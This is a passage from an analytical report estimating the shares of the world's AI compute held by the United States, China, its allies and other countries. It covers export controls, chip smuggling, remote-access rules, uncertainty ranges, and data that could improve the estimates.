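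The other option is the top tier of the withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule, a list of 18 governments. The list reflects how much American officials trusted each government with AI chips in January 2025, so it is more relevant to chips than a treaty from 1947. But it was one administration's judgment, and it upset several NATO members that the administration left out.

Fifteen places are allied by both definitions, including Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Norway. The main hosts or planned hosts of AI compute that depend on the choice are these:

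| Host | Defense treaty | Top tier | License needed because of destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | No | Yes | No |
| Ireland | No | Yes | No |
| Portugal | Yes | No | No |
| Poland | Yes | No | No |
| Thailand | Yes | No | Yes, except for American companies |
| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes, except for American companies |

New Zealand's class also depends on the choice, because the country was in the top tier but the United States suspended its defense obligations to it in the 1980s.

 

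Malaysia, the largest host outside the United States and China that researchers have identified, is not an ally by either definition. Neither are India, Saudi Arabia or the UAE, although the UAE now gets better treatment under American export law than Thailand, a treaty ally. Brazil has the largest announced projects of the six hosts in the table, at 2.5 GW, and is an ally only if the Rio Treaty is counted as an alliance.

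## What share falls under US, allied, Chinese or no rules?

American export rules apply to about 95 percent of the world's AI compute, because American companies designed nearly all of the chips. Rules that regulate facilities based on their AI compute apply to none of it, even in the United States. The other shares depend on whether we count a chip under the country where it is located, its owner's country or its designer's country.

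| Compute assigned by | Date | United States | Allied | China | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host country, counting defense-treaty allies | June 2026 | 72% | 5–16% (calc.) | about 10% | 2–13% (calc.) |
| Host country, counting the former top tier | June 2026 | 72% | 5–16% (calc.) | about 10% | 2–13% (calc.) |
| Owner | End of 2025 | 78–84% (calc.) | part of 6–12% (calc.) | about 10% (calc.) | rest of the 6–12% |
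| Chip designer | End of 2025 | 95–96% (calc.) | none counted | 4–5% (calc.) | none counted |

Figures marked "calc." are new arithmetic from published estimates. The others are Epoch AI's own.

### By host country

Eighteen percent of AI compute is outside the United States and China. Epoch AI's summary doesn't break that share down by country, so the split between allied and other countries can only be given as a range.

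Europe has roughly 5 percent of the world's AI compute, most of it in Nordic countries that are allies by either definition. If the rest of the remainder were in unallied countries, the allied share would be about 5 percent and the unallied share 13 percent.

For the opposite extreme, subtract the compute that researchers have found in unallied countries. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* uses Epoch's data to count about 700,000 H100e added between January and October 2026 in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam. That is about 2 percent of the 40 million H100e sold worldwide by then, so the allied share could be at most 16 percent. (Some of the 700,000 may not have been running, since Epoch assumed that four buildings at DayOne's Nusajaya campus opened on schedule.)

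Neither extreme is likely. The low one would put 13 percent of the world's AI compute in unallied countries, and Malaysia, the largest known host among them, can't account for most of that. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* puts the country's data center capacity at 1.4 GW. Even if all of it ran AI chips at the 1.2 H100e per kilowatt of CoreWeave's building in Norway, Malaysia would have 1.7 million H100e, or about 4 percent of the world total in November. The high extreme would mean that Singapore, India and the Gulf have no AI compute.

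The two definitions of "allied" give the same range because the data are too coarse to separate them. Moving Portugal's Sines data center from one column to the other changes the shares by only 0.1 percentage points. Moving Taiwan or Ireland could change them more, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of the AI compute in either.

The choice could matter more in future. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to the US Bureau of Industry and Security for permission to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk, and the bureau returned the applications without acting on them. If it had approved them and a third of the chips had gone to Thailand, a US treaty ally, that country would have hosted another 370,000 H100e, nearly 1 percent of the world's AI compute, all owned by Chinese companies.

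### By owner

The American share by owner takes a few more steps:

1. The five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and xAI owned about 3 percent, for a total of 74 percent.
2. CoreWeave, also American, has 850 MW of data center capacity. At 0.7 to 1.2 H100e per kilowatt, typical of H100s and B200s respectively, that is 0.6 to 1 million H100e, or 3 to 5 percent. The American total rises to about 78 percent.
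3. Chinese companies owned about 10 percent, counting smuggled chips and the smaller Chinese brands. The smuggled chips have to come out of the unassigned remainder.
4. That leaves 12 percent for everyone else, including smaller American owners.

Nvidia says sovereign AI projects made up about 15 percent of its AI sales in 2025, which gives a rough minimum for the chips held by owners in other countries. If Nvidia had two-thirds of the 13 million H100e sold that year, these projects received about 1.3 million H100e, or 6 percent of the world total. If non-American companies own those chips and American companies own the rest of the 12 percent, the American share is 84 percent.

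American companies therefore own more AI compute than the United States hosts. According to the customs estimates, about 69 percent of the world's AI compute was in the United States at the end of 2025. If foreign companies own few chips there, American companies had another 9 to 15 percent of the world total abroad, or 43 to 71 percent of the compute outside the United States and China. Richardson and colleagues attributed 48 percent of foreign data-center investment to American companies, which is consistent with this range, though their figure covers every kind of data center.

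### By designer

By the end of 2025, Huawei had delivered about 700,000 H100e and nine smaller Chinese designers about 200,000. Together these made up 4.5 percent of the world total of 20.2 million. American companies designed nearly all the rest. Epoch AI tracks only the largest designers, and the non-Chinese ones are all American, so the zeros in the table mean that any chips from other countries are too few to count separately.

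The Chinese share of new chips was smaller. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives these figures for the last quarter of 2025:

| Designer | H100e shipped | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

A single quarter's figures can be unusual, but Huawei probably won't catch up with Nvidia soon. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

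### How much does each kind of rule reach?

The table of shares shows which governments could claim authority over the chips. It doesn't show how much compute existing rules reach, which varies greatly by kind of rule. All of these shares are calculated from published estimates.

| Rule | Share of world AI compute | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|
| US transfer rules, anywhere | 95–96% | Chips from American designers |
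| US transfer rules, outside the US and China | about 18% | Chips already in third countries |
| Malaysia's export permit | 2–4% | Chips in Malaysia |
| Facility rules based on AI compute | 0% | No such rule is in force |
| US remote-access control | 2–3% | Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad |
| Model rules | 35–45% | Chips used by the five best-equipped developers |

Broadly, American transfer rules cover nearly every AI chip made outside China, wherever it is now. They also cover some chips that Chinese companies design but have made in Taiwan and South Korea. ChinaTalk cites a *Financial Times* report that the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung began pausing shipments to ByteDance and Baidu after the bureau tightened its rules for factories in November 2026. The 95 percent figure rises further if the American claim over Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C is counted.

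But the rules do very different things in different places. In mid-2026, the world's AI compute divided roughly like this:

- 72 percent was in the United States, where a company can use a chip or sell it to an American buyer without an export license. The rules matter only if somebody tries to send the chip abroad or pass it to a restricted buyer.
- 18 percent was in other countries apart from China. American law restricts where the owners can send these chips, and now restricts renting them to Chinese companies.
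- 6 percent was American-designed chips in China, where the United States can't inspect or seize them.
- 4 percent was Chinese-designed chips, nearly all of them in China.

Malaysia's permit adds a second layer of law to a small part of the 18 percent. Its first widely reported test came in October 2026, when Malaysia intercepted a shipment of servers. According to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), they were falsely declared as electric components and were on their way from one Asian country to another. At $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU, $12.2 million would buy about 250 to 340 Blackwells. The gap between Malaysia's and China's records of their server trade is about 260 times the shipment's value.

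### Facility, customer and model rules

No AI compute falls under facility rules today, but a single US rule could cover most of the AI compute in the United States. Even a threshold as high as the one in the reporting order that President Trump revoked, about 50,500 H100e at 8-bit speed, would cover much of it.

The five largest American sites in Epoch AI's database had 4.9 million H100e between them in late November 2026, about a tenth of the world total. Reports from five owners would have covered them. The database covers about 45 percent of the world's AI compute, mostly at American sites well above the threshold, so the order might have applied to a third of the world total or more. Malaysia's planned disclosure rule would apply to 2 to 4 percent.

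The American remote-access control targets a much smaller amount. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s abroad in clusters suited to advanced training, or 2 to 3 percent of the world total. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expected rented compute to make up about 24 percent of China's total by the end of 2026, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. China should have about 3.4 million H100e at home by then, so 24 percent implies another 1.1 million abroad, close to ChinaTalk's figure.

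ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent only a fifth of the computing power available to them. If that fifth is the 1.2 million H100e abroad, the total would be about 6 million H100e, far more than purchase counts suggest.

The control could cover somewhat more than the rented chips, because a supplier needs a license for all the advanced chips it sends to such a data center, including those meant for other customers. It could also cover much less, because recommender systems are exempt. DayOne gets 69 percent of its revenue from one technology company with a short-video platform, which ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance. If the same share of Nusajaya's 584,000 H100e ran only recommender systems, 403,000 would be exempt, a third of the rented total. Revenue is only a rough measure of compute use, and the company may also use the chips to train chatbots. But officials will find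 it hard to tell from outside what the chips are used for.

Rules on AI models apply to the company using the chips. The five developers with the most compute used 35 to 45 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and companies of that size probably all have models covered by the EU's or California's rules. Smaller developers and Chinese services raise the covered share. But this share overstates the rules' reach, because it counts everything these developers do with their chips, and the rules barely address most of it.

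Even if all the chips that the five developers used were in the United States, another quarter to a third of the world's AI compute would have been there too, used by others. Much of this compute runs advertising systems and other software that rules on AI models don't cover. For those chips, the main AI-specific rule is the one on exporting them, which has no effect while they stay in the country.

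### Do export controls still work after delivery?

One objection to the 95 percent figure is that export controls work best at the moment of sale. Once a chip is in a foreign data center, the US government often doesn't know where it is, and the owner may be willing to break the law.

Smuggling is strong evidence for this view, because smugglers moved chips into China even though American law applied to those chips. About 5.4 million H100e of American-designed chips were outside the United States by the end of 2025, according to the customs estimates. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e, or 12 percent of that total, were smuggled into China. Its range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, or 5 to 30 percent.

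Investigating after delivery also requires cooperation between governments, which has been patchy. In November 2026, Singaporean authorities said they had received "limited information or assistance" from the United States in a 2025 investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times. Malaysia's trade minister said on November 10 that his government wasn't investigating Megaspeed's local arm, because no foreign authority had made a formal request and there was no credible evidence. Three days later, his ministry said it was checking with customs whether any of the chips brought into Malaysia had since left the country.

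Defenders of the controls can reply that the United States still has some hold on the owner after a chip arrives, partly through the terms of sale. Under the November rule, according to National Law Review, a seller that ships without a license must tell the buyer that the buyer will need one if it later rents more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies. The seller should also keep records of how the data center checks its customers. Investigators could examine these records, although a dishonest operator could falsify them.

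Private contracts can be stricter than the law. The Straits Times reports that Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services. By contrast, Malaysian rules don't require data centers to identify their users.

Servicing gives the United States another way to influence chip owners. American export law forbids anyone to service an item that they know was exported illegally, so an owner of smuggled chips can't count on Nvidia for repairs or technical support. This is a bigger problem for a cluster of tens of thousands of chips, where some will always be failing, than for a single server. But working chips can still run, and other repairers may be willing to help.

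Control over future supply is probably the strongest leverage the US has over chip operators, because the world's stock of AI compute is growing so fast. If the stock grows 2.5-fold per year, a cloud company that has 1 percent of it and can buy no more chips will see its share fall to 0.4 percent after one year and 0.16 percent after two. Huawei makes far too few chips to replace American suppliers. An operator that wants to stay in business therefore has good reason to obey US rules even for chips it already owns.

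Companies seem to be taking this seriously. Oracle had reportedly agreed to lease Tencent 100,000 chips for five years but canceled in early November after American officials expressed concern, according to ChinaTalk. The remote-access rule wasn't yet in force at the time. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies now risk losing access to future exports if they miss the February deadline for a license.

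The threat works only if companies expect the government to carry it out. ChinaTalk is unsure whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. In its model, each additional 10 percent of Chinese companies' rented compute that the rule stops delays China's supply of compute for advanced models by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The delay could be small if the department approves most applications or interprets the recommender exemption broadly.

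American licensing can also increase China's share. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January rule on H200s could permit exports of up to one million chips. That would be about 2 percent of the world stock expected at the end of 2026. These chips would be in China but still formally subject to American transfer rules.

Cutting off future supply is also a weak threat against someone who needs the chips only once. A company that wants to run a cloud business for ten years has a lot to lose, but a developer that needs a large cluster for a few weeks to train one model may not care whether it can buy more chips next year.

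### How much can 1.5 percent of the world's compute do?

Nusajaya's estimated 584,000 H100e are about 1.5 percent of the world total, small enough to be lost in the rounding of the figures above. But a site that size would be large even by the standards of the biggest AI data centers. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record was about 300,000 H100e in June 2025, so on that trend a site of Nusajaya's size would have held it at the start of 2026.

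The time it would need for a training run follows from this formula:

Training time = total FLOP / (H100e × 1.979e15 × utilization)

At 40 percent utilization, the site would perform 584,000 × 1.979e15 × 0.4 = 4.6e20 operations per second, or 4.0e25 per day. A run of 1e26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, would take two and a half days.

According to Epoch AI, the largest training run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. The site could do that much computation in 12.5 days, and it would reach the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP in six hours.

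These times depend on several assumptions, and the table shows what happens when some of them change. All the rows assume 40 percent utilization.

| Chips and number format | 1e25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 1e26 FLOP | 5e26 FLOP (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site, 8-bit | 6 hours | 2.5 days | 12.5 days |
| Whole site, 16-bit | 12 hours | 5 days | 25 days |
| First six buildings, 8-bit | 12 hours | 5 days | 26 days |
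| One of the newest buildings, 8-bit | 2 days | 19 days | 97 days |

The number format matters because the site's chips are half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit. Epoch AI thinks most frontier runs use 8-bit numbers, but developers often keep some steps at higher precision, so a real run would probably fall between the first two rows.

The assumption about networking is more doubtful. To train one model on the whole site, the chips in all ten buildings would have to exchange results constantly over very fast links, and there seems to be no public information on whether Nusajaya has them. If it doesn't, the last row is more realistic. It shows a single building with about 75,000 H100e, assuming the estimated 302,000 in the four newest buildings are divided equally. One such building could still complete a training run of 1e26 FLOP in under three weeks.

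Utilization could also be lower than 40 percent, because chips are harder to keep working together as their number grows. At 20 percent, all the times in the table would double. The site's customers would also have to stop whatever else they were using the chips for.

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is an old benchmark for December 2026. Somebody has probably trained a larger model since, though developers rarely publish the size of their training runs. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. If that continued, a leading run at the end of 2026 would use about 5e27 FLOP, which would take all of Nusajaya four months. That is slow but feasible, so 1.5 percent of the world's AI compute could be enough to train a frontier model.

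## How far off could these shares be?

In mid-2026, the United States probably had between 65 and 80 percent of the world's AI compute, China between 7 and 13 percent, and the rest of the world between 10 and 25 percent. Compute here is measured in H100 equivalents, and each chip counts toward the country where it is located. The ranges are judgments rather than statistical intervals, because nobody has measured most of the errors. A different measure of performance could put China's share well outside its range.

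### What a partial count can rule out

Epoch AI's data center database covers about 45 percent of the world's AI compute. Suppose 90 percent of the compute in it were in one country (an illustrative figure). That country would have at least 40.5 percent of the world total. The 55 percent that the database misses could all be elsewhere or all be in the same country, so its true share could be anywhere from about 41 to 96 percent. In general:

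Lowest share = coverage × share in the database

Highest share = lowest share + (1 − coverage)

The distance between the two limits always equals the fraction that the database misses. More accurate estimates for the known sites don't narrow it much. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent for the coverage, and the limits change a lot within it:

| Coverage | Lowest share | Highest share |
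|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 97% |
| 45% | 41% | 96% |
| 78% | 70% | 92% |

These limits are cautious because small samples of AI chips can be very unrepresentative. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts Nvidia GPUs in named clusters. On July 1, 2026, it listed 20,024 standalone Blackwell GPUs in operation (those outside Nvidia's combined Grace-Blackwell systems), all belonging to German, Japanese, South Korean or Indian projects. Treating that count as a sample of the world would imply that the United States had none. Air Street Press points out that national supercomputers are easy to count, while private fleets are much larger and harder to observe.

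The database's American share of 90 percent and the customs estimate of 72 percent could both be right if about 57 percent of the compute missing from the database were American. That is believable, since the missing compute includes Amazon's standard buildings and older cloud data centers.

### Narrowing the range with owners and customs records

Companies that are neither American nor Chinese owned 6 to 12 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Suppose they kept all of it outside the United States and China, and American companies owned 48 percent of the compute there, matching their share of foreign data-center investment in Richardson and colleagues' count. The other companies' 6 to 12 percent would then make up the remaining 52 percent of that compute, so the total outside the two countries would be 12 to 23 percent of the world's compute. With 10 percent in China, the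 United States would have 67 to 78 percent.

That calculation uses no customs data, and its range includes the customs estimate of 69 percent for the same date. But the 48 percent is a weak input because it measures investment rather than chips. The US share could be as low as 54 percent if American companies owned two-thirds of the compute outside the two countries, or as high as 81 percent if they owned one-third.

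Customs data make the low end unlikely, though they contain errors too. With 31 million H100e sold by mid-2026, every million that researchers assign to the wrong side of the American border moves the US share by about three percentage points. Researchers could make this mistake by failing to subtract all the servers that American factories build for export. An error of up to two million in either direction would put the US share between roughly 65 and 80 percent.

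### Changing the measure

The choice of measure affects China's share more than anyone else's, because its chips differ most from the rest. These are rough estimates of its share under five measures, including smuggled chips:

| Measure | China's share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Inference Performance Index | 5–6% | Mid-2026 |
| 8-bit operations (H100e) | 9–10% | End of 2025 |
| 16-bit operations | about 10% | End of 2025 |
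| Memory bandwidth | about 15% | End of 2025 |
| Chip power | about 15% | End of 2025 |

The choice between 8-bit and 16-bit operations matters less here than in the cluster dataset by Pilz and colleagues. Most current AI chips do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, and if all of them did, the two measures would give identical shares. The main doubt concerns Huawei's 910C. The company hasn't published an 8-bit speed for it, so You and colleagues assume it is about double the 16-bit speed. If the chip has no faster 8-bit mode, China had about 250,000 fewer H100e at the end of 2025, and its share was 9 percent instead of 10.

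Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip reads data from its memory, and it often limits how fast the chip can run a finished model. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100 and 8 for the B200. The B200 is about 2.4 times as fast by this measure, almost the same as its advantage in 8-bit operations, so comparing chips by bandwidth instead would hardly change how much a Blackwell counts relative to an H100.

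Measuring chips by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed makes a big difference for the H20, which is slow at arithmetic but has memory at least as fast as the H100's. China's 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100e. If each counted as one H100, China would have 3.3 million H100e of a world total of 21.5 million, or about 15 percent. A full conversion to bandwidth would also credit Huawei's chips, which would raise China's share, and the H200s in other countries, which have 43 percent more bandwidth than H100s and would lower it.

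Measuring by power also gives China a larger share, because its chips are less efficient, and it can misrepresent growth in compute. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's Horinger site will have about twice as much IT power in early 2028 as in November 2026, but only 1.7 times as much compute.

In November 2026, Epoch AI published its Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many AI agents a chip can serve at once. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article from the Russian technology site iXBT, the index assumes the model already has 262,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in memory for each request and must process about 1,000 new ones. The result depends on arithmetic speed, memory size and bandwidth, the links between chips, and support for low-precision numbers. By this measure, one Nvidia GB300 equals eight H200s.

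Blackwells made up 50 percent of the world's 8-bit compute in mid-2026 but 73 percent of its capacity on the index. Other chips provided the remaining 27 percent of capacity, so their share on the index was a little over half their share of compute. If China had 9 percent of the compute and no Blackwells, its share on the index would be about 5 percent. Its smuggled Blackwells might raise that to 6 percent. This calculation treats Chinese chips as average non-Blackwell chips. Epoch doesn't appear to have published national shares on the index.

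Bandwidth and the index are both meant to measure how well chips run finished models, but China's share differs by a factor of about three between them. The index gives much more weight to large systems with fast links between chips, which China mostly lacks.

The index itself is uncertain. When Epoch tested it with the model Kimi K3, the GB300's actual throughput was about half of what the index predicted. However, an agent benchmark in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* found a much larger gap between chips than Epoch's eightfold one. Each GB300 served 57.5 agents at once and each H200 served 1.4, a ratio of 41. On workloads like that, older chips and most of China's chips would add little computing capacity.

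The choice of measure affects whether China exceeds a compute cap proposed in Washington. According to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, suggested capping China's total AI compute at 10 percent of American capacity. His proposal also considers memory and network bandwidth. At the end of 2025, China was already over the cap, with about 14 percent of the American total in 8-bit operations and more than 20 percent in memory bandwidth. Measured by the Inference Performance Index, China would have been under the cap in mid-2026, at about 7 or 8 percent.

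### Chips that are sold but not running

Chips sitting in warehouses or in buildings without power change national shares only if they sit there longer in some countries than in others.

Suppose the United States received 72 percent of all chips sold, and sales grow at the recent rate. If American data centers took two quarters to install their chips and all others took one, the United States would have 67 percent of the installed compute. If the delays were reversed, it would have 76 percent. A one-quarter difference is plausible because the largest campuses are mostly American and often wait for power, while Huawei and smugglers may deliver to data centers that are already running.

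Installed chips may also sit idle, but they still count toward their host countries' shares. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Bloomberg report that parts of Asia had spare computing capacity after the United States restricted rentals to Chinese companies in November 2026.

Chip retirements affect these shares less. The oldest chips in the Chinese count are Nvidia A100s and A800s bought legally between 2020 and 2023. They amount to about 100,000 H100e, so scrapping all of them would lower China's share at the end of 2025 by half a percentage point. The change would be smaller if other countries scrapped their old chips too.

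Counting announced sites as if they were running causes much larger errors. *Tko predvodi utrku u AI čipovima i infrastrukturi?*, in the Croatian computing magazine Mreža, credits ten countries with large AI clusters equivalent to 79 million H100s, including 39.7 million in the United States, and attributes the data to Epoch AI. But companies had probably sold only about 50 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2026, so the ranking apparently includes planned clusters. The United States has only half of the ten countries' total in this ranking, partly because the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have announced a few enormous projects.

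Air Street Press avoids this problem by listing planned chips separately. In July 2026, its index listed 100,128 Grace-Blackwell GPUs in operation, 308,640 being installed and 1.66 million announced. Humain's Saudi project alone could have up to 600,000 GPUs, about six times the number of Grace-Blackwells the index listed in operation worldwide.

### Do the datasets confirm each other?

Several figures in these comparisons come from the same estimates. Epoch AI uses its sales estimates in its ownership data, data center estimates and coverage figure. The first estimate of Amazon's Trainium sales also relied on two campuses in the data center database. Comparing that estimate with Amazon's data centers would therefore have overstated how well the two sets of figures support each other.

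A single mistake can therefore affect several results at once. Suppose Epoch AI has underestimated Nvidia's prices, and Nvidia sold a fifth less compute through 2025 than estimated. The world total would fall from 20.2 million to 17.6 million H100e. China's share would rise from 10 to 11.5 percent if the estimates of its chips stayed the same, since those for Huawei and smuggling don't depend on Nvidia's prices. With the same mistake in the latest sales figures, the data center database would cover about 52 percent of the world's compute instead of 45.

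The estimates also depend on a figure for Huawei's output. Epoch uses a higher figure for 910C production than Bloomberg's. If Bloomberg's is right, China's share at the end of 2025 was about one percentage point lower than Epoch's estimate. ChinaTalk's count would have the same error, and the customs estimate might too, since it also needs a figure for Chinese production.

Publications that reuse Epoch's data, such as those from the Federal Reserve and Banyan Hill, don't add independent support. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a dataset on memory and other AI chip parts that is also based on the sales estimates.

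### What independent counts suggest

The best outside check on China's share is the Chinese government's total, which implies a share of about 10 percent at the end of 2025. However, the world total used to calculate that share comes from Epoch.

ChinaTalk has also estimated how much compute China needs, without counting chips. Its demand-side analysis starts from the work that Chinese AI systems do:

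1. Chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses need about 237,000 H100e running continuously.
2. If chips that serve models are busy 55 percent of the time, that work requires 431,000 H100e.
3. Training adds about 128,000, for a total of roughly 560,000.
4. If only 20 percent of all China's chips are in use at any given moment, the whole stock is 2.8 million.

This is the same total as in ChinaTalk's count of chips, which includes compute rented abroad. The two authors didn't compare numbers until they had finished, but the agreement is still weak evidence. ChinaTalk puts the share of chips in use at 10 to 30 percent, which gives 1.9 to 5.6 million H100e. One of them acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong and the errors happen to cancel out.

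Spending provides another rough check. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five American hyperscalers would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, and that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would spend $102 billion, or 12 percent of the combined total. That is higher than the roughly 5 percent of the world's new compute that China probably gained that year, but Chinese companies get less rated compute for their money, and some of the spending is on buildings or on data centers abroad. The projection leaves out large buyers in both countries, so it can't show whether China has 8 or 12 percent of the stock, but it does make a share several times larger hard to believe.

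### The ranges for mid-2026

| Location | Central estimate | Range | Largest source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 65–80% | How much compute American companies keep abroad |
| China | 9–10% | 7–13% | Smuggling |
| Everywhere else | 18% | 10–25% | Hardware that passes through for assembly or resale |

The Chinese range uses the low and high ends of Epoch AI's smuggling interval and assumes that smuggling continued at a proportional pace in early 2026. The high end is less certain than the low end. Epoch published its estimate in April 2026, when the press was reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. ChinaTalk now cites reports that the company bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, or roughly 150,000 to 210,000 chips at analysts' estimated Blackwell prices. Many of those chips may have stayed outside China, but the estimate could still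 rise.

The three shares have to add up to 100 percent, so they can't all be at the high or low ends of their ranges. A high share for other countries would most likely mean a low one for the United States.

### Data that would narrow the ranges

Reports from a few companies on where their chips are would reduce the uncertainty in the American share most. The five hyperscalers, SpaceXAI and CoreWeave owned about 78 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If each published its H100e by country, without naming sites, only 22 percent would remain to be located. Chinese companies own about 10 percent, nearly all of it in China, so the American share would be uncertain by at most about 12 percentage points, wherever the remaining owners keep their chips.

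Shipment-level customs data would help most with countries that servers may only pass through, such as Mexico and Malaysia. If each record gave the chip model, quantity and final recipient, researchers could tell whether a server was staying in the country, and they wouldn't have to guess how much compute a dollar of trade represents. The US government could start by publishing national totals from the monthly shipment reports it now collects, which wouldn't reveal anyone's orders.

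A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location, with an update whenever somebody sold, moved or scrapped it. It would replace the assumptions about installation delays and retirement with real dates. Smugglers wouldn't report honestly, but if a chip went missing, investigators could at least start from its last recorded owner and location.

Location checks are more useful against smuggling because they don't rely on the owner's word. They would work only on chips built or updated to support them. But at the recent growth rate, chips sold after the checks began would make up 60 percent of the stock after one year and 84 percent after two.

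Reports from a few operators could also show how much compute Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk finds that three sites in Johor hold about 94 percent of the foreign compute that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. None of these measures would cover Huawei's chips inside China. Outsiders could estimate those more accurately if the Chinese government explained which chips its national total includes and whether that total uses chip speeds that assume sparsity.
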